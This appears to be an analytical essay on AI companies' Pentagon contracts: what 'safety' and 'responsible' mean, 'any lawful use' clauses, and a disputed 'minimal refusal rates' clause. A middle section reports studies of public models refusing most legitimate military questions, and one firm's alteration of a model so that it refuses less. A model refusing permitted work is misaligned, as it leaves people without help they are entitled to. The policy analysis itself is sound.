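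In his essay, Amodei describes safety partly as a matter of what a model won't do. Companies can build guardrails into models to "prevent them from helping to produce bioweapons", and Anthropic also runs filters that in some models account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (June 2025) promises an "unwavering commitment to safety" and lists as an improvement that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". In Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), the company's head of public sector calls them "safe, reliable, and capable". Anthropic's announcement treats refusal as a defect the company has reduced, whereas Amodei's essay treats it as a safeguard. The two need not contradict each other, since Anthropic says the government models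 went through the same safety testing as its other models.

OpenAI's use of the word "safety" changed over time. In October 2024 it defined safety as a value in its national security work with the words "Our goal is to protect people from harm", and repeated its ban on harming people or developing weapons. In its July 2026 principles, it wrote of protecting people from "serious threats to safety and liberty", and accepted that this can involve force. The main source of the harm to be prevented had changed from misuse of AI to criminals and enemies. The change was only partial, because OpenAI already hoped in 2024 that AI would "enhance security". *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI's general account of safety, also lists "authoritarian regimes pulling ahead of democratic ones" among the risks, so helping a democratic army can itself be safety work under that definition.

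"Responsible" has a similar range of meanings. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties stronger protections to more dangerous models, and the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter measures because of it. In July 2025 Anthropic announced its Pentagon award as a way to advance "responsible AI in defense operations". In the announcement, it mentioned Claude's use in classified military workflows and at a national laboratory whose research includes nuclear deterrence. According to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026), the Pentagon now takes "Responsible AI" to include "any lawful use". Anthropic and the Pentagon could therefore both endorse responsible AI while disagreeing about the clause that ended their relationship.

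OpenAI's use of the word "security" raises the question of whose security it means. Its 2024 statement mentions security alongside human rights. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* calls frontier AI safety "a national security and public safety issue", which makes safety and security hard to separate. In a text on security for its OpenAI for Countries programme, which is aimed at foreign governments rather than armies, OpenAI begins with its mission to benefit all of humanity. The first principle it then lists is to "Extend and maintain our technology leadership", and the third is to keep the most advanced AI infrastructure in America. A foreign government might reasonably ask how much the programme would do for its own security.

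### What researchers have found

Anyone can pick quotations to suit a case, so a systematic count would be better evidence. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) come closest to this in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, a study of OpenAI. They collected 424 articles from the company's website and 180 publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They counted terms for 75 concepts, used software to group related phrases, and read the texts that mentioned ethics.

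On OpenAI's website, mentions of "safe" and related words rose from 24 in 2021 to 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024. "Ethics" and related words appeared in only 16 of the 424 website articles (3.8%), compared with 31 of the 180 publications (17.2%). One of those 16 articles used the word only to describe a new executive's previous job. Wilfley and her co-authors conclude that OpenAI has absorbed ethics into the language of safety and risk, and they see "ethics-washing", the use of ethical talk to protect a reputation.

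The figures support the first conclusion better than the second. The yearly totals are raw counts, so they also rise when OpenAI publishes more, and a company can behave ethically without using the word. The study does show that OpenAI writes differently for academics than for the public. It also shows that word counts can mislead because meanings change. In 2017, "policy" was very common, but mostly as a technical term in machine learning, and it usually referred to rules and governance only later. The meaning of "safety" could have changed in the same way between civilian and military texts, but nobody appears to have published a study that measures this.

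*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a qualitative study of the US Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds a theme of "AI nationalism" that ties the technology to democracy and American enterprise. It argues that this leaves less room for criticism.

Khlaaf and Myers West make the most direct charge, "safety revisionism". In engineering, safety means keeping the risk of harm below a level society has agreed to tolerate. They trace this definition to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr held that experts should measure a risk and that the public, through its institutions, should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers express such limits as failure rates. A safety function at the lowest of four standard levels may fail up to one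 time in ten when needed, and at the highest level no more than one time in 10,000.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies use the vocabulary of safety engineering without its numerical targets. A "safety case" is traditionally a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for one particular use. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set a target, which Khlaaf and Myers West consider backwards because someone outside the company should set the target first. Anthropic's policy refers to models that don't "cause large-scale catastrophe", but gives no threshold that anyone could test. Khlaaf and Myers West also think this usage has made safety easier to dismiss. In 2025, Vice President JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" but praised reliable power plants, which safety engineering had made possible.

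The companies can reasonably argue that traditional methods need a defined use, and a general-purpose model has thousands. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that evaluators should then test each military use separately, as aviation regulators certify each aircraft design. This would be slow, but the stakes may justify it. Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they treat the catastrophic risks the companies warn about as speculative. Amodei reports mid-2025 measurements indicating that models may have doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to making biological weapons.

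Their paper is also a conceptual argument with chosen examples, so it can't establish that the companies' language lowered any military standard. Later events do fit their worry. In his January 2026 memorandum, as Rosen quotes it, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon was using the AI laboratories' own term, "alignment", to state how much risk it would accept. But the department may well have wanted to move fast whatever terms the laboratories had used.

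### Safety as a private veto

Critics on the other side think the companies use safety language to claim too much power for themselves. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Anthropic's case before the federal appeals court in Washington. After a different court ruled for Anthropic in August, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that it can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The institute adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical tool creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

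Anthropic can answer part of this criticism. The department had accepted the limits when it signed, the company had no technical means of enforcing them, and Amodei offered to keep the models available while the department moved to another supplier. Thayer's point about lawful operations is harder to dismiss. Amodei wrote that where mass surveillance is legal, this is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. He may be right, but in that case the company is using a contract to correct what it sees as a failure of the legislature. The usual justification for such limits is that any seller may refuse a sale. The two sides mainly disagree about how far that holds once an army depends on the product.

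Anthropic's own warnings have made its position more difficult. *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that the company helped make the case that frontier AI is powerful enough to need controls like those on nuclear weapons. The government then used the same reasoning to say that the technology can't be left in private hands.

Thayer and Khlaaf would probably agree on little else, but both object to life-or-death decisions being made by people who aren't accountable enough to the public. In a summary of her paper from the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf says that AI laboratories are leaving these decisions to "those with little public accountability". Thayer wants "those most accountable to the American people" to set the terms of war, meaning the president and the officials who answer to him. Khlaaf and Myers West instead want legislatures,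 courts and civil society to settle how much risk is acceptable before the military fields a system, which would constrain the Pentagon at least as much as the companies.

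## What the military contracts ask the companies to supply

When the companies defend their military work, they mostly discuss who may use a finished model and for what. Their contracts cover much more. In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract records, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The records concern the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments.

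The government blacked out large parts of the papers it released. It had released only one contract for classified networks, OpenAI's, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' versions. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (July 2026) that the Pentagon had given "virtually no details" about the terms of its classified agreements. The Pentagon had announced these agreements on 1 May with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The released papers are good evidence of what four companies promised in 2025, but they show very little of the classified work that followed.

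### The 2025 agreements, duty by duty

OpenAI's award came first, in June 2025, a month before the department announced all four together. Under the official notice, which DefenseScoop quoted, the company was to develop prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". "Enterprise" is the Pentagon's word for the administrative side of running the armed forces. OpenAI focused on that side in the blog post that The Washington Times quoted, mentioning better access to health care for military families, easier use of purchasing data and "proactive cyber defense". These uses may well be part of the work, but the quoted passage gives no indication that the notice listed warfighting first.

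All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from warfighting and automated decision-making to logistics and military intelligence. The contracts all mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Presumably the military tries a model on its own problems and reports where it fell short, and the company then adjusts it. Anthropic publicly described a similar plan to develop prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data". Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrower set of examples, so the department's data would change the model itself.

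Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that Anthropic and OpenAI were still proclaiming red lines on autonomous weapons long after they had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems". The released text does not establish that these systems are weapons. An autonomous system can be a supply drone or a program that repairs software, and neither is a weapon under Directive 3000.09. The contracts involved autonomy from the start, but the redactions make it hard to learn what kind. The department added more deliverables in later versions, and the government withheld their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

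All four agreements include a provision for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other. The companies could receive test data for military uses, briefings on operations and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they would brief officials on how their models perform, what people use them for and where they expect the technology to go. This makes sense for a buyer that doesn't yet know what the product is good for. The four companies also learn what the Pentagon plans to buy and how it will judge the products, which would be valuable information for competitors outside the agreements.

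The companies also advise the Pentagon on strategy. Google agreed to "inform" the AI strategy of the department and of CDAO, the office that made the awards. (The department renamed the office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).) All four companies give feedback on the department's plans for adopting frontier AI. Google was also supposed to brief officials on "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", in classified and unclassified settings, and to lead seminars on responsible AI. Because the companies sell models, they have a financial interest in how much AI the Pentagon decides it needs, as the Pentagon presumably knows.

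Engineers and policy experts from all four companies agreed to hold tabletop exercises with the Pentagon, in which participants talk through an imagined situation and decide what they would do at each stage. This may be the most useful duty on the list for safety, because an engineer who watches officers rely on a model's answers under time pressure could learn things about overreliance that would not show up in laboratory tests.

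"Risk forecasting" comes closest to the companies' own safety language. The companies agreed to predict the dangers their next models might bring and to hold exercises to identify possible threats, so that the department could "avoid strategic surprise". Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the laboratories' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and tend to stress risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race. She also considers it a conflict of interest for a company to report on the risks of its own product, and would rather rely on independent assessment.

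Leaving the developer out would probably make the forecasts worse, despite its conflict of interest, because it usually knows the most about a model it has not released yet. It matters more whether anyone else checks. DefenseScoop asked CDAO whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models before the awards, and did not get a full answer. The department does run its own evaluations of each new Claude model before operational use, so at least in that case it doesn't have to take the company's word.

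### Engineers with the commands

OpenAI's role grew under an amended contract dated 27 February 2026, in which it agreed to embed engineers within the military to help government employees set up and use its system. The engineers can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands (the headquarters that direct American operations in a region such as the Middle East), and to the component forces under those commands.

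OpenAI also announced this arrangement but emphasized safety, while the contract language that The Intercept quotes is about support. In its post on the agreement, OpenAI said that its engineers would help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". It cited their presence as additional assurance that the military could not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

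The same engineer can help military users with the system and watch for misuse, and an engineer who sits with the users is more likely to notice misuse than one in San Francisco. But someone whose daily work is to make the system useful to a command is in an awkward position to object to how the command uses it. The engineer also can't discuss classified details with colleagues who lack the clearance.

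The amendment has a section on "System Oversight" that might explain how much authority these employees have, but the government blacked out all of it. The Intercept points out that the documents it received on Google and xAI contain no such section. The omission proves little so far, because the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

### How a government model differs

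The companies also supply models that the public can't use. Anthropic (2026) says it was the first frontier company to provide custom models for national security customers. The Pentagon has used its Claude Gov models through other firms' platforms since March 2025, though Anthropic didn't announce the models until June. A source told Nextgov/FCW that they could run in top-secret environments.

Claude Gov differs from the public Claude partly in its training. Anthropic built it on feedback from government customers, and lists four improvements:

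- it refuses less when it handles classified material
- it understands intelligence and defence documents better
- it is more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security
- it interprets complex cybersecurity data better

Most of this list is about skill. Only the item on refusals concerns what the model is willing to do, and the likely reason for it is that intelligence analysts read documents marked "secret" all day. A public model might be wary of such a document because the person who pasted it in probably shouldn't have it. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for how much less the model refuses.

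The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's terms of use were looser too, and even allowed offensive cyber operations, such as breaking into an adversary's computers. A contract that allows such operations doesn't ensure that the model will help with them, because its training may still lead it to refuse. A model may also be capable of helping with a forbidden use that it hasn't been trained to refuse, so that only the contract prevents it. Anyone who wants to know how cautious a government model is would need to see both the terms and the results of refusal tests, and the public rarely sees either.

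OpenAI's public position is stricter. It said in its February post that it was not giving the department "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, and was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. This would still allow it to supply a model that refuses far less than ChatGPT does, because such a model can still have safety training.

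Tailored models seem to be spreading beyond intelligence work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials described early "enterprise deployments of military-tuned frontier AI models" as the department prepared to replace Claude.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

It is unclear how far OpenAI agreed to reduce refusals. The records behind The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* include an updated version of OpenAI's contract, P00003, which lists the testing, evaluation and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among the company's deliverables. These models are "designed for national security use cases" and "have minimal refusal rates". On 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the government both signed a separate document indicating that the company accepted P00003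 that day.

OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the released document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department. He said OpenAI rejected the wording, the department agreed to remove it, and the signed contract does not include it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with the company.

The government's handling of the document has made this hard to check. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked about the clause, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer because the department needed more time to look into it.

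A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised a full account and then stopped replying. Some days later the lawyer said that the document was not the final version after all and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. No corrected contract appears to have become public by early December 2026.

OpenAI's account is plausible. Negotiators exchange drafts all the time, and an agency can easily release the wrong file. The paper from 6 February doesn't refute it either, since OpenAI may have signed a later text of P00003 without the phrase. On the other side are the lawyer's first answer and the missing final text. Bliss's denial is also narrower than Evans's, because a contract version that a later one has replaced would no longer be "active". OpenAI published other clauses of its classified agreement in February,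 so it can evidently release contract language when it wants to, and a single paragraph would probably settle the matter. (The Intercept has a quarrel of its own with OpenAI, which it discloses: it sued the company in 2024 for training ChatGPT on its articles.)

Even by OpenAI's account, the department proposed the wording. The work on Mission Models also seems to have continued after the argument about how to define them, because the agreement of 27 February has a section with that heading, though the government blacked out all the text under it.

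The phrase is vague because the document does not specify which requests the model should stop refusing. Khlaaf thinks it probably means "little or no safeguards on the model". A milder reading is that the department wanted a model that almost never turns down a legitimate request by mistake. The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for drone strikes. That restriction is sensible for the general public, but it makes the model useless to an air force planner who needs that help.

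### How often models refuse military questions

Tests on public models help explain why the Pentagon would ask for this. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. The questions, whose main author was a Special Forces veteran of 20 years, had to be realistic, common and likely to trigger a refusal. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a judge model judged whether the answer was a flat refusal, a deflection (vague generalities or a change of subject) or an admission of ignorance. The researchers compared three judge models, and each pair agreed at least 98.6% of the time.

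The table gives results for a selection of the models, in per cent. "Other" covers blank answers and admissions of ignorance.

| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 25.8 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 33.5 | 13.4 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 42.1 | 12.8 | 45.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 12.8 | 45.1 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 38.0 | 1.2 | 60.3 | 0.5 |
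| GPT 5.2 (OpenAI) | 4.2 | 0.6 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 1.8 | 0.0 | 98.2 | 0.0 |

A company's published rules are a poor guide to how its public model behaves. xAI never had a clause against military use, yet Grok 4 refused exactly as often as Claude 4.5 Opus. OpenAI deleted its military ban two years before this test, yet GPT 5.2 refused more than twice as often as either. Refusal rates also varied with a model's settings. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the questions when it answered directly and 83.3% when it reasoned first.

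Training a model for military use doesn't necessarily stop it from refusing. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for the armed forces. Its EdgeRunner 20B, a military version of one of OpenAI's open models, refused 96.7% of the questions, almost the same as the original (97.0%). When the company altered the model to answer 93% of the questions, its scores on other military tasks fell by 14% on average. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that the military needs models whose later training never included the safety data that causes such refusals, though they would keep many other safety behaviours.

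GPT 5.2's 95% refusal rate doesn't show how often it would refuse soldiers in practice, because the veterans deliberately chose questions that models were likely to refuse. EdgeRunner AI also has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models fail. It keeps the questions private, so outsiders can't judge whether each one is as legitimate as the researchers say, although US military personnel and civil servants can ask for an audit. On 1,500 machine-written variations, the refusal rates fell to 80.5% for GPT 5.2 and 29.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The researchers tested public versions of the models, and newer models have since replaced several of them.

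Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, got almost the opposite result. They gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and asks what limits it. The answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the attackers must take feasible precautions. Qwen 3 Next 80B had the highest refusal rate, 1.7%, and most models refused no questions.

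The two studies asked for different things, so their results don't really conflict. Johns and colleagues screened their questions to avoid violence, so that keywords alone would not trigger a refusal, and they asked models to pick the right rule from three options, which is very different from asking how to carry out an attack. DeepSeek R1 refused least often of the public models in the veterans' test but had the second-highest refusal rate in the Johns study. It would be wrong to quote either study's result as the general rate at which models refuse military questions.

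Johns and colleagues also measured accuracy. The best models scored about 95%. Mistral 7B refused nothing and got almost a fifth of the questions wrong. Even the stronger models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning. A refusal is annoying and could be dangerous in an emergency, but it is easier to notice than a confident wrong answer about how to treat a prisoner. Lowering the refusal rate does not prevent such wrong answers.

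The military's complaint about public models is fair, at least on questions about violence and weapons. It is a good reason to build government models but a much weaker reason to remove contractual limits, since a model can answer nearly everything an analyst asks while the contract still rules out a few uses. This seems to have been true of Claude Gov. According to the undisputed facts in the court's order, Anthropic "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from its government customers, apart from the negotiations over the usage limits.

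### Partners or sellers?

Usage policies are written for a seller who hands over a finished product and a buyer who decides how to use it. Some of the duties in these contracts fit that arrangement, since large business customers also expect training, briefings and engineers on site. The scale of the work is uncertain. HigherGov, a site that collects procurement data, lists OpenAI's award as worth up to $1,999,999, although the official notice put it at $200 million. The smaller figure may be only a first instalment. The contracts also show only what the companies promised, and the companies may have done less.

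After delivery, Anthropic does little more than respond to feedback, as an ordinary seller would. The work before delivery goes beyond what software vendors usually do. It includes refining the product for the customer's wars, briefing the customer on its enemies' methods and helping shape its strategy. Goodfriend described engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. The released pages don't show involvement that close, partly because the government blacked out so many of them, but they do show that all four companies signed up as development partners. OpenAI also took on a role in operations by placing engineers at the commands.

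Helping the military adapt a model gives a company more influence than a usage policy does, because the company learns early what the customer wants and can decline to build it. It also gives the company more responsibility. If it has helped adapt a model to intelligence work or autonomous systems, it can't easily claim that it merely sold a general-purpose tool, even if it never learns what a particular unit did with the model.

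## The "any lawful use" clause and what it permits

A company that helps the Pentagon adapt a model must still agree with it on how the military may use the result. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued a six-page memorandum setting out the Pentagon's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). It was one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). In the strategy memorandum, he gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to write "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services.

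The order comes in a paragraph on what "responsible AI" should mean, where Hegseth complains that "ideological 'tuning'" distorts a model's answers and that usage policies may limit lawful military work. A slanted model is less accurate for everyone who uses it, whereas a usage policy restricts what the customer may do with the answers without changing them.

The department had already asked Anthropic for such a clause in autumn 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant for the department's three million staff. That version would also have covered the department's contractors and subcontractors. The memorandum then required such a clause from all companies.

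An ordinary usage policy lists forbidden uses, and a customer who wants one of them has to negotiate with the supplier. A supplier that accepts an "any lawful use" clause can object to a use only if it is illegal, and the customer's own lawyers are the first to decide whether it is.

What the clause permits also depends on what counts as law. In a note on LexBlog, a law firm interpreted Hegseth's memorandum to mean that there should be no usage limits beyond those in statutes, and said that the department had not yet released the contract wording. But the most detailed American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which is Pentagon policy rather than statute, so the department can change it. The memorandum also provides for a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements". It is unclear whether the board could waive the directive, which has its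 own waiver procedure. Either way, the department has a good deal of control over any limit that depends on its own policy.

### OpenAI's agreement, phrase by phrase

OpenAI published two paragraphs of its 27 February agreement, then two more sentences on 2 March. OODA Loop's *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* points out that OpenAI claimed the same two restrictions Anthropic had fought for while accepting the standard Anthropic had rejected. The published wording shows how OpenAI could do both.

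The agreement lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes" and adds "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". The reference to applicable law adds little, since a lawful purpose already complies with the law. The department sets its own operational requirements, so they can hardly restrain it. The protocols might restrain it, but the published text does not identify them.

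OpenAI's public red line prohibits any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract is narrower. The department may not use the system to "independently direct" such weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Because of the word "independently", this restriction doesn't cover using a model to recommend targets to a person who then approves them.

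The condition about human control is the bigger problem. As Senator Warren wrote to Hegseth in July, no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is looser than human control. If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the condition doesn't stop OpenAI's model from directing it.

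OpenAI's lawyers could argue that appropriate human judgement is a form of human control. Otherwise the sentence would have almost no effect, and courts generally avoid interpreting contract terms that way. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI would have to win it against the institution that wrote the directive. The contract likewise rules out automated high-stakes decisions, OpenAI's third red line, only where the same authorities require a person's approval.

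Another sentence cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, and requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. This requirement is useful, but it presupposes that the military may put AI in such systems.

The February text on surveillance mostly lists rules that already bind the department. They include the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence work. The contract adds a ban on "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". A programme with some constraints arguably falls outside this ban, and the words "as consistent with these authorities" seem to make its scope depend on existing law. The department also may not use the system for domestic law enforcement,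 except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other law permit it.

The March sentences are stronger. They forbid the department to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department also accepted that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal information it has bought. The lawful-use agreement therefore prohibits a practice that may well be legal.

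The scope of the ban depends largely on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Intelligence agencies often collect Americans' data as a by-product of watching someone else, and Warren asked whether the department's agreements allow such "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". During its own negotiations, Anthropic had worried that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The March text does not clearly cover surveillance that nobody intended. It also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so the department could argue that the ban goes no further than the law. But that reading would make it hard to explain why the two sides mentioned purchased data.

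OpenAI also says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the services without a new agreement. The company reports this in its own words and does not quote a contract term to that effect.

OpenAI also claims that the agreement refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", and that the department would therefore have to keep to current standards even if the government later relaxed them. The published wording supports this fairly well only for the directive, which it cites by date. It also gives years for the National Security Act of 1947 and FISA, but lawyers routinely cite those acts that way, and Congress has amended both many times. Phrases such as "applicable law" and "Department policy" have no date and would normally mean the rules in force at the time of use.

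Even the dated citation appears in the sentence about testing, while the sentence about directing weapons refers to department policy in general. The unpublished part of the contract may include a term that more clearly fixes which version of the law applies, but OpenAI has not quoted one.

If the department broke the terms, OpenAI says, it could end the contract. It also relies on technical safeguards that it runs itself.

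### The other agreements

Anthropic's two prohibitions were simpler. They apparently applied regardless of what the law allowed, so a change in the law would not have changed them. Outsiders know these terms through the court's description and the emails it quotes. The full policy is not public, so it is hard to tell how Anthropic defined "mass" or "autonomous", if it did.

Google's 2026 agreement for classified work reportedly covers any lawful government purpose. xAI reached an agreement on classified systems in February, a few days before OpenAI did. The texts of the Google and xAI agreements are not public.

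On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet publicly released a model when Warren wrote her letter. The companies' technology would go onto networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which hold classified data, for "lawful operational use". It is not clear whether "operational" narrows the permission or just describes the use. Several of the eight mainly sell chips or cloud computing, so the phrase may mean different things in different contracts.

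| Agreement | What the public can read | What is missing or known only from reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon | The court's description of both prohibitions, and extracts from emails | The full policy and any definitions |
| OpenAI, February and March 2026 | Two paragraphs, two later sentences and a heavily redacted copy | The remaining terms |
| xAI, February 2026 | No contract text | The terms |
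| Google, 2026 | No contract text | "Any lawful government purpose", from reports |
| Eight companies, 1 May 2026 | The department's announcement | The terms, and whether they are the same for everyone |

Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether they were identical, whether the department had offered any company narrower language than it offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's February wording still applied on 1 May. The differences matter because the department can choose between suppliers, so the most permissive contract sets the practical limit for the whole department. If OpenAI's contract forbids tracking Americans with purchased data and another company's doesn't, an official who wants to do it can use that company's model.

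### Tracking Americans with purchased location data

Many phone apps record where their users go, and brokers sell the records. Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of location data covering ten million phones in the United States. It asks a model to work out where each owner lives and works, and which of them attended political demonstrations. No human staff could do this for ten million people, but a model might do it fairly cheaply.

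Anthropic's prohibition would rule this out because the office is watching the movements of millions of Americans. One harder case would be a dataset that the office bought to study a foreign port but that also includes American sailors. The two sides would have to argue about whether using it counts as "mass surveillance", but not about whether it was legal.

Under a bare lawful-use clause, legality is the only question, and the department could probably buy the data from a broker and analyze it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. It did not decide whether the government needs one for data that a broker sells to anyone who pays. Warren writes that the department regularly acquires large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. Some uses could still be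 illegal, such as punishing people for what they said at a demonstration, and internal privacy rules would apply.

A clause tied to present law gives the same result, because present law contains the same gap. The clause makes a difference only if the law later becomes looser, in which case the supplier could hold the department to the older, stricter rule. If Congress tightened the law, the new statute would bind the department whatever the contract said.

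OpenAI's amended agreement handles this case better than the clause it is built on. The office is deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data, which is almost exactly what the March text describes. The office might argue that the records are not "personal or identifiable information" because they carry advertising numbers rather than names. That argument would be weak here, since the model's task is to work out where each person lives. It would be stronger if the office only wanted to count the people who had crossed a bridge.

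### Letting a model choose a drone's targets

In the second case, a model receives video from an armed drone and a description of enemy vehicles. It picks out a truck, and the drone attacks without anyone approving that target. The system is an autonomous weapon under the Department of Defense's directive.

Anthropic's prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare would exclude a weapon that chooses its own targets, however well the model performed. A lawful-use clause would not exclude it, because no American law bans such weapons. Any attack would have to comply with the law of war, whether a person or a program chose the target. The department's directive would also require testing and, for most such weapons, approval by senior officials. If the department waived that approval, using the weapon would probably not become unlawful for the purposes of the contract.

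A clause that actually locked in current law would keep the 2023 directive's requirements in place even if the department later dropped them. This would be useful to a supplier worried about unreliable weapons, but it would not forbid the drone, because the directive allows autonomous weapons that pass review.

Whether OpenAI's contract permits this drone depends on whether any rule "requires human control" of it, and the department could plausibly argue that none does. OpenAI is confident that its models can't power such weapons largely because of its technical arrangements.

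| Case | Flat prohibition | Lawful-use clause | Clause tied to present law | OpenAI's published wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location data, under current law | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden if the tracking is deliberate |
| Location data, if Congress bans such purchases | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Drone, under the 2023 directive | Forbidden | Allowed, with department review | Allowed after review and testing | Arguable |
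| Drone, if the department abolishes its review | Forbidden | Allowed without review | 2023 review and testing still required | Testing still required; the rest arguable |

If a person has to approve each target, the directive treats the weapon as semi-autonomous, and even Anthropic's prohibition would probably not apply. But the person may have five seconds to look at each truck and may almost never disagree with the model. None of these clauses clearly covers that case, which may be the more common one. Hegseth's memorandum sets up a project called Agent Network to develop AI for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it). A language model could do most of that work with a person nominally in charge throughout.

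### Who decides what is lawful

The government's main argument for the clause is accountability. In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the troops. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) makes the same point, referring to the "Constitutional chain of command". Officers answer to elected leaders and can face a court martial if they break the rules.

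The argument is most persuasive in wartime. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the red lines. A commander under attack could then have to wait for the company to respond. The court described this as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. The court's view is fair to Anthropic, but a ban that only the vendor can lift would feel much like a veto to the commander. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

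There is also a practical case for uniform terms. An officer who uses several models through one platform should not have to remember which company forbids what. The court accepted that the department may choose its own supplier, so it can make the clause a condition of sale. (How far it may punish a company for refusing is a separate question.)

These arguments apply better to the drone than to the location data. A military unit may have seconds to respond to a missile, but an office that wants to map the movements of ten million Americans can usually wait for a decision from a lawyer, a judge or Congress. A supplier's refusal to help with the mapping would not endanger troops in a battle.

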